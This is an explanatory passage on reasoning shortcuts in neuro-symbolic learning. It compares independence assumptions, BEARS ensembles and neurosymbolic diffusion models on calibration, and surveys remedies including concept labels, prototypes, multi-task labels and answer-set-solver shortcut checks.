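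Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires had argued earlier in 2025 that independence is not an issue in neuro-symbolic AI. Their test used pairs of images of 0s and 1s, labelled true or false for "not both are 1", and the network that assumed independence learned the digits well. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this problem has no shortcuts. When the label is false, both images must show a 1, so the network can learn the 1s from those pairs and then the 0s from mixed pairs. Independence did no harm because the labels left no uncertainty about the digits.

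Several networks were compared on both problems. Calibration error measures how far a network's confidence is from its accuracy, in percentage points. The "uniform" loss pulls the network towards equal probability for all combinations that fit the label. A joint network has one output for each of the four combinations, and a stepwise network predicts the second digit given the first.

| Network and loss | "Not both": digits correct | Calibration error | "Exactly one": digits correct | Calibration error |
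|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.2 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Stepwise, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.1 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Joint, uniform loss | 75.7% | 0.8 | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| Stepwise, uniform loss | 88.8% | 15.0 | 51.0% | 10.2 |

For "exactly one", nothing in the data favours either reading, so we can expect only about 50% accuracy, and the useful result is a low calibration error. The stepwise network could represent uncertainty between the two readings, but with the semantic loss it was just as overconfident as the independent network. The uniform loss removed most of this overconfidence but worsened digit recognition on the problem without shortcuts. No combination of network and loss did best on both problems.

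### BEARS and diffusion models

BEARS (Marconato et al., 2024) trains several networks and averages their predictions. Each network treats the atoms as independent, but an extra loss term encourages the networks to learn different shortcuts. Suppose one network predicts (1, 0) for a pair of images and another swaps the digits and predicts (0, 1). Their average gives each of these combinations a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0. The label remains certain, but the disagreement shows that the digits are ambiguous. In the driving example, the averaged predictions would be uncertain for pedestrians and red lights but confident for green lights, which play a different role in the rules.

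The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues reports that BEARS made systems more aware of their shortcuts than other common ways of estimating uncertainty, and that 5 to 10 networks were enough. BEARS still multiplies the computation needed for training, and it can miss a shortcut that none of its networks has learned.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in 2025, need only one network. They start with every atom hidden and reveal the values over several steps. Within each step, the atoms are independent given the values already revealed. For the pair of images above, the model might first reveal the left digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The next step can then give the right digit the other value, so the two allowed combinations have probability 0.5 each. If the model revealed both digits in the same step, each of the four combinations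 would again have probability 0.25. Because the atoms are independent within each step, the model can reuse existing methods for fast inference. Its loss also includes a term that rewards uncertainty about the atoms. According to Marconato and colleagues, the diffusion models matched or beat BEARS on calibration and on recognising concepts in unfamiliar data.

Neither method teaches the network the right meanings. Both show a person which atoms not to trust, so the person can label the most uncertain ones. This worked better than labeling examples chosen by the uncertainty of an ordinary DeepProbLog-style system, which often assigns high confidence to its mistakes.

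### Removing the shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), an early analysis of remedies, found shortcuts difficult to deal with. The easiest remedies to apply need no labels for the atoms but rule out only some shortcuts. For example, a system can be trained to redraw each image from the network's reading. If the network reads both 2s and 5s as "4", the reading doesn't determine which digit to draw, so this training penalises merged digits. It doesn't penalise swapped digits, since the system can learn to draw a 0 whenever the reading is "1".

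Labelling some atoms is more reliable. If a classifier reads each digit separately, one labelled image of a 0 is enough in principle to exclude the swap, and labelled examples of three digits are enough to identify all four in a 4×4 Sudoku. A network that processes both images together needs labels for all four pairs, because 16 mappings fit "exactly one" and each labelled pair rules out only half of those that remain. In the overview by Marconato and colleagues, labelled atoms prevented all shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes but not on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes.

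*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses prototypes to reduce the number of labels needed. The network turns each image into a vector, and a concept's prototype is the average vector of a few labelled examples. The system classifies a new image by its distance from the prototypes. If the vectors of each concept form a separate cluster, this method removes as many shortcuts as labelling every example. It significantly improved results on digits, shapes and the driving scenes in BDD-OIA, but it didn't eliminate shortcuts in the driving scenes.

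Training on several tasks at once can also help, if the tasks break the right symmetries. Take the two examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 again, and add further labels for the same pairs:

| Labels for each pair | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Four mappings satisfy both the sum and the product, although Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended one does. Neither result changes if the network swaps the 4 and the 5, the 2 and the 3, or both pairs. The comparison rules out the three unintended mappings because it depends on the order of the digits.

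Such mistakes are easy to make by hand, so a program that checks for shortcuts is useful. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use an answer set solver to search for a mapping, other than the intended one, that satisfies every constraint in the knowledge. They prove that this check finds a shortcut exactly when one exists. In their example, a network has to tell apart four kinds of image, which stand for the digits 0 to 3. The only constraints are that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight mappings fit, even if every digit must be used exactly once. Fixing the second digit as 1 reduces them to two (the paper gives four), and then fixing the first as 0 leaves only the intended one.

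A second algorithm adds constraints automatically until no shortcut remains, which takes at most one round for each alternative mapping. Checking only that no two digits can be swapped can miss shortcuts. Suppose each of three digits must be one more than the previous, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks this rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy it just as 0, 1, 2 does.

Deciding whether knowledge is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. The check also requires explicit constraints, and it examines the knowledge, not the trained network. The experiment with five sums showed that a system can misread most digits even when only the intended mapping fits.
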